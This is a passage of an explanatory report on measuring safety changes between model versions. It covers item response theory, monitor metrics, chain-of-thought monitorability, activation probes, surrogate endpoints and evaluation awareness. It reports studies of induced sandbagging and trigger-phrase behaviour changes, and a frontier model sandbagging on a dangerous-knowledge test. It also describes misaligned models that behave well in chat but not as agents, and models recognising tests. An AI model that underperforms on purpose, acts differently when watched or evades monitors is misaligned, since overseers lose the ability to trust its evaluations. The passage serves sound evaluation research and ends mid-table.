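A test can have high reliability but low responsiveness. Suppose many models' true failure rates on a safety test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points (invented figures). Reliability, the share of score variance due to real differences, is then 20²/(20² + 3²), or 0.98. The smallest change the test can detect between two versions of a model is 2.80 × √2 × 3, or about 12 points. If the models' true rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points,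 reliability would fall to 0.5, but the minimum detectable change would still be about 12 points.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found the reverse pattern in psychology, where some effects that nearly always replicate are useless for ranking people. In one task, participants recognise a large letter faster than the small letters it is made of. The effect was about the same size in two sessions three weeks apart, but the intraclass correlation between sessions was zero, so a person's result in one session did not predict their rank in the next.

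Hedge and colleagues explain this with the formulas for the two uses. Variance between people is in the numerator of the intraclass correlation, but it adds noise to a test of the average effect. An experiment therefore works best when the effect is the same for everybody. In a comparison of two model versions, the items take the place of the people. An update that raises the failure probability equally on every item is the easiest kind to detect, because its ω² in Miller's planning formula is zero.

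Low reliability is still a warning if it comes from measurement noise, because noise hides changes as well as differences between cases. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* criticises studies that treat poor reliability as harmless for group comparisons. Evaluators need to know the standard error itself, because a reliability coefficient also depends on how much the tested models differ from one another.

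### Short tests that separate models

The largest psychometric study of safety benchmarks so far built tests for telling models apart. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight benchmarks to 192 models, with one response per item at temperature zero. They modelled the probability that a model gives the response a benchmark rewards as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

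where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply P rises with ability. Ability here means a tendency to give the rewarded response, such as a refusal.

Across 134 models with complete scores, three factors explained 77% of the variance in abilities: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a factor labeled contextual harm. Scores on the test for refusing harmless requests tended to move in the opposite direction from scores on the tests for refusing harmful ones. If an update made a model refuse more of everything, its scores would rise on the harmful-request tests and fall on the harmless-request test, and a plain average could hide much of the change.

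The researchers dropped items on which every model got the same result, since these can't separate models. For their short tests, they then chose items with high information, a²P(1 − P). At equal discrimination, an item that a model passes 98% of the time has 8% as much information as one that it passes half the time. Both choices suit ranking models, but an item that every current model passes is where a new weakness would be easiest to see, because any failure on it would be new.

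A 25-item test estimated strictness with a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. If the errors for two versions of a model were independent, the versions would have to differ by about 0.19 for the difference to be detected reliably. Some of the error would cancel because both versions answer the same items, but the study doesn't measure how much. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to rank models almost as the full benchmarks did. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports that such adaptive tests need about a hundredth of the items, at least on benchmarks whose items differ widely in discrimination.

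Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest short tests to check for changes after fine-tuning or minor updates. In their experiments, they told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, a simple form of sandbagging (deliberately misrepresenting one's behaviour in a test). When the instruction applied to every request, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the pass rate on a typical item from 50% to 84%. A 40-item test flagged 84% of these cases. Estimated ability rose by only 0.24 to 0.35 units when the instruction was limited to one category of harm or to requests after a trigger phrase.

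Person-fit, a different statistic, caught most of the narrow changes. It measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is given its ability. Passing hard items while failing easy ones, for example, is improbable. With a false-positive rate of 10%, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs in which one category had changed and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which everything had changed.

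Item-level results also revealed differences between models with nearly the same abilities. A 40-item test could separate all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. More than half of those 41 pairs were snapshots or sizes of a model from the same company, the study's closest equivalent to successive versions. The models in those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Some of those disagreements would occur even if the same model answered twice, but an evaluator who kept only the ability estimates would miss all of them.

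### What a doubled failure rate does to each metric

A monitor is a model or classifier that watches another model for misbehaviour. Researchers usually describe its performance with one of four metrics:

- Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right.
- F1 combines precision (the share of its flags that are right) with sensitivity, as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).
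- AUROC is the probability that it gives a random failure a higher score than a random acceptable output. Guessing gives 0.5.
- g-mean² is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A monitor that flags outputs at random gets at most 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing gets 0.

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and an update doubles the failure rate of the monitored model.

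| Metric | 2% of runs fail | 4% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs flagged | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| g-mean² | 0.76 | 0.76 |

(Example figures. The AUROC assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread.)

Accuracy barely changes, and only because this monitor is wrong more often on failures than on acceptable outputs. F1 improves even though the model has become worse, because a larger share of the flags are now correct. AUROC and g-mean² stay the same because they are calculated from rates within the failures and within the acceptable outputs, so the number of each doesn't affect them. Of the five figures, only the share flagged shows that the model now fails more often.

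Accuracy can also change because a model has become less consistent. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason more briefly and had other models predict their answers to related questions from their written reasoning. In 11 of 15 cases, the reasoning improved the predictions significantly less after training than before. In most cases where the improvement shrank, over half the loss came from the trained models answering less consistently. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no predictor can be right more often than that, however informative the reasoning is.

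AUROC also stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. The earlier update that makes every reply worse by 0.17 standard deviations therefore raises the failure rate from 2% to 3% but can leave AUROC unchanged when it is computed separately for each version.

AUROC can reflect that change if the evaluator uses the two versions as the classes, instead of failures and acceptable outputs. It is then the probability that a random reply from the new version scores as more harmful than a random reply from the old one. A shift of 0.17 standard deviations raises this probability from 50% to about 55%, which takes about 550 runs per version to detect, nearly as few as comparing the averages. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how extreme they are. In the earlier example, where a random 1% of replies became worse by three standard deviations, the probability would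 rise to 50.5%. Detecting that would take about 56,000 runs per version, compared with 17,000 for the average score and 5,600 for the failure rate.

### Noise from a small number of failures

Sensitivity is calculated only from the failures, so its precision depends on how many there are. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 failures for each version, the standard error of each sensitivity is 5.7 percentage points. The minimum detectable change is about 22 points if the variance stays the same, or about 25 points for a fall and 17 for a rise if the change in variance is included.

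At a failure rate of 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,500 runs to collect 50 failures. With that many runs, the evaluator could detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3.3%, but could reliably detect a drop in the monitor's sensitivity only if it fell from 80% to about 55% or lower.

Multiplying sensitivity by specificity to get g-mean² doesn't make small changes easier to detect. With about 2,450 acceptable outputs and a specificity of 95%, g-mean² is 0.76 with a standard error of 0.054, nearly all of it from the sensitivity, and the minimum detectable change is about 0.21. The product also hides which rate changed, since a sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 80% gives the same 0.76. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the OpenAI paper that adapted g-mean² for this purpose, reports that specificity is often close to 1, so the metric mostly tracks sensitivity.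 On several of the paper's tests of misbehaviour, however, low specificity was the main reason for low scores. The paper also reports the two rates separately for tests where both can be measured, which avoids the ambiguity.

### A decline that came from the choice of items

The OpenAI paper studies monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour, for example from its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). In one kind of test, the model answers a question many times with a hint in the prompt and many times without. The monitor then reads the chain of thought and decides whether the hint influenced the answer.

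Nobody can label the individual answers, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

R = (p1 − p0) / p1,

where p1 is the rate of hinted answers with the hint and p0 the rate without it. If the rates are 85% and 25%, R is 0.60/0.85, or 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets full marks for sensitivity. If it flags fewer, its sensitivity is the share it flags divided by R. This adjusted sensitivity, multiplied by the geometric mean of the specificities with and without the hint, gives the version of g-mean² for these tests.

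The g-mean² metric is meaningless for a question on which the hint has no effect, so the researchers originally dropped every question where the measured p1 was no higher than p0. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this rule misled them. One test gave models questions about dangerous knowledge and told them that they would not be deployed if they showed advanced expertise. During training, a frontier model mostly stopped sandbagging on this test, and noise came to dominate the metric. As a result, g-mean² appeared to fall, as though the model had begun to hide its sandbagging.

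With 30 runs in each condition, a hint that does nothing will often seem to have an effect. If the true rate is 25% in both conditions, the measured effect is positive for about 44% of questions and averages about 10 percentage points among those. R is then about a third, so under this metric the monitor should flag a third of the hinted answers even though the hint caused none of them, and a monitor that correctly flags nothing scores 0.

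An invented example shows how this lowers the average score even when the monitor gets no worse at detection. Suppose the monitor always scores 0.8 on questions where the hint has a real effect and 0 on the others. Early in training, the hint has a real effect on 60 of 100 questions, and about 18 of the other 40 survive by chance, so the average is 48/78, or 0.62. Later, the hint has a real effect on only 5, and about 42 of the other 95 survive, so the average is 4/47, or 0.09.

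A stricter rule would keep only questions whose measured effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. This removes most of the questions that passed by chance, but if the same runs are also used to compute the metric, the remaining effects will tend to be overestimated, as significant results from low-powered tests are. Suppose a hint's true effect is to raise the rate from 25% to 35%. The measured effect would pass the test only about 13% of the time, and when it did, it would average about 29 points, nearly three times the true effect. The metric would then set the monitor's expected flag rate on hinted answers at about 64% instead of 29%.

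Guan and colleagues remove most of this bias by splitting the runs at random:

1. They use 60% of the runs, or 18 per condition, to decide whether a question passes the stricter rule.
2. If it passes, they calculate g-mean² from the other 12 runs per condition.
3. They still drop the question if those 12 runs show no positive effect.
4. They average over the remaining questions.

A lucky result in the first part no longer inflates the estimate, because the second part is independent of it. But step 3 still selects cases using the same runs as the estimate. For a true effect of 10 points, the average estimate among cases that pass step 3 would be about 21 points. This inflation matters little for strong effects, and weak ones rarely pass step 1. The larger problem is low sensitivity to weak effects. With 18 runs per condition and a starting rate of 25%, an effect has to be about 42 points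 to pass step 1 with 80% probability.

The researchers also don't report a result if fewer than 10% of a test's questions have a positive effect. Questions that survived the old rule by chance had kept the test above this threshold, but under the new rule it fell below the threshold from about step 600 of the training run, and the apparent decline disappeared from the results. In the invented example, about 6 of 100 questions would survive in the later stage, so there would be no reported result there either.

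For tests without hints, the threshold is three cases of the behaviour. Three cases are enough to calculate a sensitivity, but too few to compare two sensitivities. If a monitor catches all three, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 100%.

A gap in the results can itself be a sign of change. In the sandbagging test, the important change was that the warning had almost stopped affecting the model's answers. The measured effect p1 − p0 shows this directly, but g-mean² cannot. The filter can also select different questions for two versions, so the comparison loses the benefit of pairing and may match easier questions against harder ones. An evaluator comparing versions should therefore report the average effect over all questions, and calculate g-mean² on the questions that pass the filter for both versions.

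### Uncertainty that more runs cannot remove

Some of the metric's uncertainty would remain even with unlimited runs. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, studied causal recall, which is the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. An answer counts as hint-caused if the model would not have given it without the hint. They proved that if the monitor flags a share T of all hinted answers, causal recall lies between

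(T + R − 1)/R and T/R,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit is the adjusted sensitivity in g-mean². It assumes that as many of the monitor's flags as possible fell on answers the hint caused, while the lower limit assumes that as many as possible fell on the others. Fu and colleagues note that Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits in separate work.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint (p1) and 25% of the time without it (p0). A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers then has a causal recall between 43% and 85%. More runs would estimate those two limits more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together. Unless a limit is cut off at 0% or 100%, the distance between them is p0/(p1 − p0), so only a lower starting rate or a stronger hint can narrow it. If the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, the limits are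 equal. Guan and colleagues recommend tests with a low starting rate for a similar reason, such as open-ended questions instead of multiple choice.

The upper limit can rise even when the monitor flags a smaller share of the hinted answers. Suppose an update makes the model follow the hint less often, so that p1 falls from 85% to 55%, and the monitor now flags 50% of the hinted answers instead of 60%. The upper limit rises from 85% to 92%, while the lower limit falls from 43% to 8%. The reported sensitivity would go up, but true recall could have risen or fallen.

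Fu and colleagues found a case like this when they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to describe in its reasoning how hints influenced it. On logic questions with suggested answers, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points, while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. Both scores rose in most of their experiments, which is more encouraging but still doesn't prove that recall improved. Without further assumptions, an improvement is certain only if the new version's lower limit is above the old version's upper limit, and sampling noise makes the required gap larger.

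### Can a probe's average score track a changing model?

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states while it processes text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. An evaluator could therefore use probes to score every output of every model version.

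The probes were trained on synthetic conversations and performed somewhat worse on other data. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting to the training data noticeably improved their AUROC. Even a probe with a high AUROC could perform poorly at the thresholds that matter in practice. The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but on the test data the probes detected at most 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed ambiguous ones. If only 2% were high-stakes, most of the flags from the probe that detected 43% would be false positives.

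Calibration, the match between scores and actual probabilities, also got worse. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send uncertain cases to a larger model, but they couldn't treat a score of 0.5 as the most uncertain, so they used the median score instead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) likewise uses AUROC to judge probes because no threshold is comparable between familiar and new data.

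A model's average probe score depends on the absolute values of the scores, which AUROC ignores. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the average is a reliable way to track changes in the model. An update changes the internal states that the probe reads, and this can shift every score even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose failures score 2.33 standard deviations higher than acceptable outputs on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the average score rises by only 0.047 standard deviations. Detecting this takes about 8,400 runs per version, compared with 1,100 if the evaluator could count the failures directly. Even if the extra runs are feasible, a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in all scores would look like a doubled failure rate, and running the probe on more outputs would only make the false signal more significant. For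 a monitor with a fixed threshold, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in all scores would roughly double a false-positive rate of 1%, again with no change in AUROC.

An evaluator can look for such a shift by passing the same fixed texts through both versions. Any difference in average score must then come from the models' internal states, not from what they write. Subtracting that difference would remove a uniform shift, but not one that depends on the kind of text. Labelled outputs from both versions would give a more direct check.

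A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio tested this by adding a probe's direction to the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and checking whether the behaviour changed. For deception and high-stakes awareness, the directions that detected best were not the ones that changed the model's behaviour most. An update could therefore alter the behaviour while barely changing a good detector's scores. Both probe studies trained and tested each probe on a single model, so they provide no evidence that an average score can track changes between versions of a model.

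### When detection is the quantity of interest

A developer who relies on a monitor needs to know whether it still works after an update. For this purpose, g-mean² has the advantage that it does not depend on how often misbehaviour occurs. If training makes misbehaviour rarer, F1 falls even when the monitor catches the same share of it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a monitor with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If misbehaviour fell from half of all cases to 1%, the monitor's F1 would fall from 0.99 to 0.66, while its g-mean² would stay at 0.98.

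The evaluator can also collect failures in settings where the model fails often. Detecting a fall in a monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 290 failures per version. Collecting them takes 14,500 runs on ordinary requests if the model fails 2% of the time, but only 580 in a setting where it fails half the time. Guan and colleagues use coding tasks that a model should be able to pass only by cheating, and they add tests of harmless behaviour in case better-behaved models no longer misbehave often enough to measure. This approach depends on the monitor catching these failures about as well as it catches those in ordinary use.

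Lewis-Lim and colleagues used g-mean² for this kind of comparison when they asked whether training a model to reason more briefly makes its reasoning harder to monitor. They found that monitorability held up even when the reasoning became much shorter, and fell mainly under very heavy compression.

AUROC is useful for choosing between detectors before anyone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable. Once a monitor is in use, it runs at one threshold, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate at that threshold show more directly whether an update has weakened it. The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how the monitor is used. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' probes miss too much at a rate of 1% to be used alone. They catch far more at 20% to 40%, and those rates may be tolerable if a larger model checks every flagged case.

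## When can a proxy stand in for the safety outcome?

Developers want to know how much harm a model will cause in real use, but most safety evaluations measure something easier to observe, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests in a test. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. A heart drug is supposed to prevent deaths, but deaths can take years to accumulate, so a trial may measure blood pressure or heart rhythm instead. Such a substitute is called a surrogate endpoint, or proxy. With enough runs, an evaluator can detect almost any change in a proxy, but can't tell from those runs alone whether harm changes along with it.

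### Drugs that improved heart rhythm and raised mortality

In the 1980s, researchers hoped to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks by suppressing patients' extra heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this idea in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients took one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 took a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial after following patients for ten months on average, because those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). Yet *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

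The trial is a standard example in the debate that Fleming and DeMets (1996) helped to start with *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. They argue that a proxy can replace a clinical outcome only if a treatment's effect on the proxy reliably predicts its effect on the outcome, so a correlation between the two isn't enough. Patients with more extra heartbeats may well die sooner, which helps doctors identify who is at risk, but this doesn't show what happens when a drug removes the extra beats, because the drug may also affect the heart in other ways. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, therefore also requires a proxy to capture all of the treatment's effects on the outcome.

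*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, called the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, a treatment raises the proxy and a higher proxy is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A safety patch could improve a proxy while making the safety outcome worse, even if the two usually improve together across models. Suppose that models with higher refusal rates generally give less help with dangerous requests. A patch might raise the refusal rate on blunt requests while making the model more willing to help when a user splits the same request into innocent-looking steps.

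Even a very accurate predictor of harm can fail in this way. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Such a model will misestimate the effect of a treatment that works through a mechanism the recording doesn't show. The same caution applies to an activation probe with a high AUROC.

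### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test of whether a treatment affects the proxy must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. To make this practical, he required that the treatment provide no further information about the outcome to someone who already knows the proxy. For two versions of a model, the condition is

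P(harm | proxy, version) = P(harm | proxy).

An evaluator can check whether a proxy misses changes in harm by having experts compare replies that received the same label and judge whether the new version's are more harmful than the old version's. For example, the refusal rate fails this check if the new version's refusals contain more usable detail.

But a proxy can fail this condition and still track changes well. The invented judge from earlier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% for both versions. When the true failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the share of flagged replies that are real failures rises from 26% to 34%. Knowing the version therefore adds information to the judge's label, so the condition fails. However, the share of all replies that the judge flags still rises by 0.8 points for every point of increase in the true failure rate.

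Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004) show in *Prentice’s Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* that, for normally distributed measurements, a proxy meets Prentice's original definition only if it correlates perfectly with the outcome once the effect of treatment has been removed. Prentice later wrote that he had wanted to stress how rarely an early proxy gives direct information about a treatment's effect on a later outcome.

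Alonso and colleagues distinguish between predicting a patient's outcome from the proxy (the individual level) and predicting a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the proxy (the trial level). An evaluator who wants to know whether an update has made a model more dangerous needs a proxy that works at the trial level.

A proxy that works within each trial may still fail to predict treatment effects across trials. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves this with a constructed example. In every trial, the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's condition holds. But a higher proxy improves the outcome in half of the trials and worsens it in the other half, so the size of a treatment's effect on the proxy doesn't help predict whether the outcome will improve.

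### Learning from past changes

To validate a proxy at the trial level, an evaluator needs a history of past interventions, such as earlier updates to a model. The evaluator measures how much each intervention changed the proxy and the outcome, then fits a line predicting the change in the outcome from the change in the proxy. The trial-level R² is the share of the variance in outcome changes that the line explains. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest change in the proxy for which the evaluator can be confident that the outcome changed too.

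Suppose that in past updates, the real failure rate changed by an average of half a point for each one-point change in a benchmark failure rate, and that the real changes scattered around this line with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (all figures are invented). For a new update, the 95% interval for the real change extends about 1 point either side of the predicted change. The evaluator can be confident of a real rise only if the predicted rise is above 1 point, which requires a benchmark rise of more than 2 points. A million benchmark runs would measure the benchmark change almost exactly but would not reduce the scatter. If the benchmark changes had a standard deviation of 2 points, R² would be 0.8, so even a proxy this good can't establish a real change below about 1 point.

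Real proxies can be much worse predictors, even when they look almost identical to the outcome. Alonso and colleagues examined a trial of a treatment for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart after a year, and the proxy was losing at least two lines after six months. They analysed 37 medical centres as if each were a separate trial and found a trial-level R² of 0.38 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.61), too low for the six-month effect to predict the one-year effect accurately. Each centre had only 2 to 18 patients, so noise in the two estimated effects may have raised or lowered the R².

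### Applying the method to language-model evaluations

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level validation to products built on language models. An intervention is any change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model. Its eval effect is the change in an offline test score. Its online effect is the change in a user outcome, such as the share of support requests resolved. A large A/B test would measure the online effect by giving the old and new versions to random groups of users.

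Schultzberg uses these effects to derive a rule for deciding whether a new change needs an A/B test. If the change's eval effect makes a zero or negative online effect sufficiently unlikely, the team ships the change without a test. If the eval effect makes a positive online effect sufficiently unlikely, the team drops the change. Otherwise, the team runs the test.

To estimate the rule, the team has to allow for noise in its past measurements, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

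observed R² = κ(proxy) × κ(outcome) × true R².

Each κ is the reliability of the measured effects. In Schultzberg's invented example of a customer-support agent, the two values are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 would be measured as 0.24. The correction subtracts the known noise variances from the measured variances before calculating R².

In the same example, the team accepts a 10% risk that a shipped change doesn't help users, so it can ship a change only if the eval score rises by at least 2.9 points. Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes, drops 6%, and leaves the other 80% for A/B tests. Halving the noise in the eval would lower the threshold to 2.4 points. By the same formula, the threshold would still be about 2.2 points with a perfectly precise eval.

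Schultzberg simulates histories of 100 to 400 past interventions but doesn't state a minimum number. The target in the table is that at most 5% of shipped changes fail to help users.

| Past interventions | Average share of shipped changes that don't help | Histories that miss the 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The rule meets the target on average, but a team has only one history of interventions. With 100 interventions, it has a one in five chance of getting a rule that misses the target. Noisy measurements make the problem worse. With 200 interventions and noise variances twice the variances of the true effects, the corrected R² was typically off by 0.22 to 0.28.

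Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a record of 32,487 experiments that tested different headlines for the same articles. The analysis used 183 headline changes from an exploratory part of the archive. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it conveyed what readers would get. The online outcome was the share of people who clicked.

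Both measurements were fairly precise, with κ values of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Shipping a headline without an A/B test would have taken a rise of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule required A/B tests for all 183 changes. R² was also low for each of ten types of headline change, at most 0.15, although each type had only 9 to 27 examples.

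This tests the method more than it tests language-model evaluations in general. A headline can attract clicks by withholding information, so clarity was unlikely to be a good proxy for clicks. The result does show that a precise score can be almost useless for predicting the outcome. All the outcomes in the paper are product metrics, and a safety developer would find outcome data harder to collect.

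### Why safety histories are hard to build

Safety outcomes are often very noisy because failures are rare. Suppose people label 1,000 real replies from each version, and about 2% are failures. The standard error of the difference in failure rates is then 0.63 percentage points. If the true effects of updates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, κ for the outcome is 0.19, and even a perfect proxy would have an observed R² of only 0.19. The noise variance would be more than four times the variance of the true effects, a much higher ratio than in the noisiest case in Schultzberg's simulations.

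Developers also have few comparable updates to learn from. OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, one of the few to compare predicted and real failure rates, covered four releases. Even with 20 updates and no measurement noise, an estimated R² of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.77.

A developer could build a longer history by training many small models with slightly different safety data, then measuring the easy-to-measure proxy and a harder-to-measure outcome on each. Chang, Kuo and colleagues' comparison of 150 small models suggests this is feasible. The developer would still have to assume that the relationship between proxy and outcome also holds for real updates of a much larger model.

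Pooling different kinds of change to get a longer history can create a correlation between eval effects and outcome effects that doesn't exist within any one kind. In one of Schultzberg's examples, eval effects have no predictive value within either of two classes of change. But one class has higher average effects on both the eval and the outcome, so a line fitted to all the changes has an R² of 0.81. Comparisons between very different models carry the same risk. Newer models may do better on a safety benchmark and also cause less harm because many parts of their training have improved. That correlation doesn't show that a small patch that improves the benchmark score will reduce harm.

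A history of releases is also a selected sample, because developers are more likely to release models that pass their safety tests. This selection can make a proxy look better than it is. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the history contains only changes with above-average measured eval effects, and the noise-corrected R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

Once a team uses a proxy to decide which changes to release, the proxy can also stop predicting the outcome without anyone noticing. Schultzberg simulated a product where the changes with the largest eval gains stopped helping users partway through the simulation. The share of shipped changes that didn't help rose to 31%, above the promised limit of 10%. The remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, because the team no longer tested the changes with the largest eval gains. When the team also ran A/B tests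 on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations.

A safety team could apply this remedy by comparing the old and new versions in real use for a random sample of updates. That would work for common, minor failures, but measuring catastrophic ones this way would mean waiting for the harm to happen.

### Refusal rates and benchmark failure rates

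In the deployment-simulation study, replaying ordinary conversations nearly always predicted the direction of large changes in real failure rates, while OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts did about as well as chance. This suggests that realistic prompts matter more than difficult ones for predicting changes, though the comparison covered only 13 large changes.

The same judge scored the simulated and the real conversations, so its mistakes could have made the simulation look more accurate than it was. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the proxy and the errors in the outcome raised the estimated R² to 0.98, when the true value was 0.6. The failures the judge identified in real conversations are also themselves a proxy for harm.

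*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes most benchmark scores as proxies of proxies. A set of scenarios stands in for an idea such as safety, and a score for the model's output then stands in for behaviour in those scenarios. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed, 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and 68% tested isolated, single-turn exchanges. Only 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

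A change in a score doesn't necessarily produce a proportional change in harm. Yu and colleagues make this point about toxicity scores, and it also applies to refusals. If each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds independently with probability 2%, a user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Halving the probability per attempt to 1% halves the risk for a user who tries once, but lowers it only to 87% for a user who tries 200 times.

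The number of failures in real use also depends on how often users make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by the share of such requests in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, and estimated about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity.

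Suppose an update lowers the failure rate by one point for self-harm and raises it by one point for hate and toxicity. The average of the two benchmark scores stays the same, but real failures rise from about 80 to 89 per million queries by the same calculation. The calculation relies on an unvalidated assumption about the proxy, that the model fails as often on real requests in a category as it does on the benchmark's requests.

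Yu and colleagues also estimated the potential harm from poor replies to teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. In a comparison of two versions of one model, the number of users mostly cancels out, unless the update changes who uses the model or what they use it for.

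A benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests can have a much higher failure rate than ordinary use, where such requests are rare. Benchmark failure rates are therefore not lower bounds on deployment risk in general, though the review's suggestion to treat them that way is a useful caution about untested risks. We also can't tell from two lower bounds which version of a model is riskier.

### Questionnaires

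In a questionnaire-style test, a model is given a description of a situation and asked what it would do or which action is right. For example, one question in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, has the model imagine it is a babysitter and choose between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions poorly predict what the same model will do as an agent.

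Their argument rests on the differences between the two tasks. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue, and often a list of possible actions. An agent may have to work out the issue from a stream of emails, files and messages that never mention it directly. The agent builds its own actions from many small steps and adjusts to the results. It also works inside a scaffold, which can give it a memory and prompt it to plan.

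Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. This gap makes a questionnaire a bad measure of how dangerous an agent is, but a questionnaire could still detect change. If agents' failure rate were always 20 percentage points higher than their questionnaire answers implied, the gap would cancel out in a comparison of two versions.

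Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite a more damaging result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which standard safety training based on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. The intervention improved the proxy without fixing the outcome, which is the failure that trial-level validation is meant to detect. This is only one intervention, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and leave open how large the difference usually is.

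A developer could measure how closely questionnaire scores match behaviour by giving a series of model versions both the questionnaire and a set of realistic agent tasks. Even a strong relationship would hold only for scaffolds like those in the tasks. Other companies can build the model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and an update may affect behaviour differently in each.

### Models that recognise a test

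Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that questionnaires rely on the assumption that behaviour carries over from the test to real situations. Most other benchmarks rely on it too, and it can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

If the model recognises the test in a share r of runs, then

measured failure rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't).

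The second rate is the one that matters in real use, provided the model rarely misclassifies real use as a test. An update can change r as well as either failure rate, as in this invented example.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which the model recognises the test | 20% | 60% |
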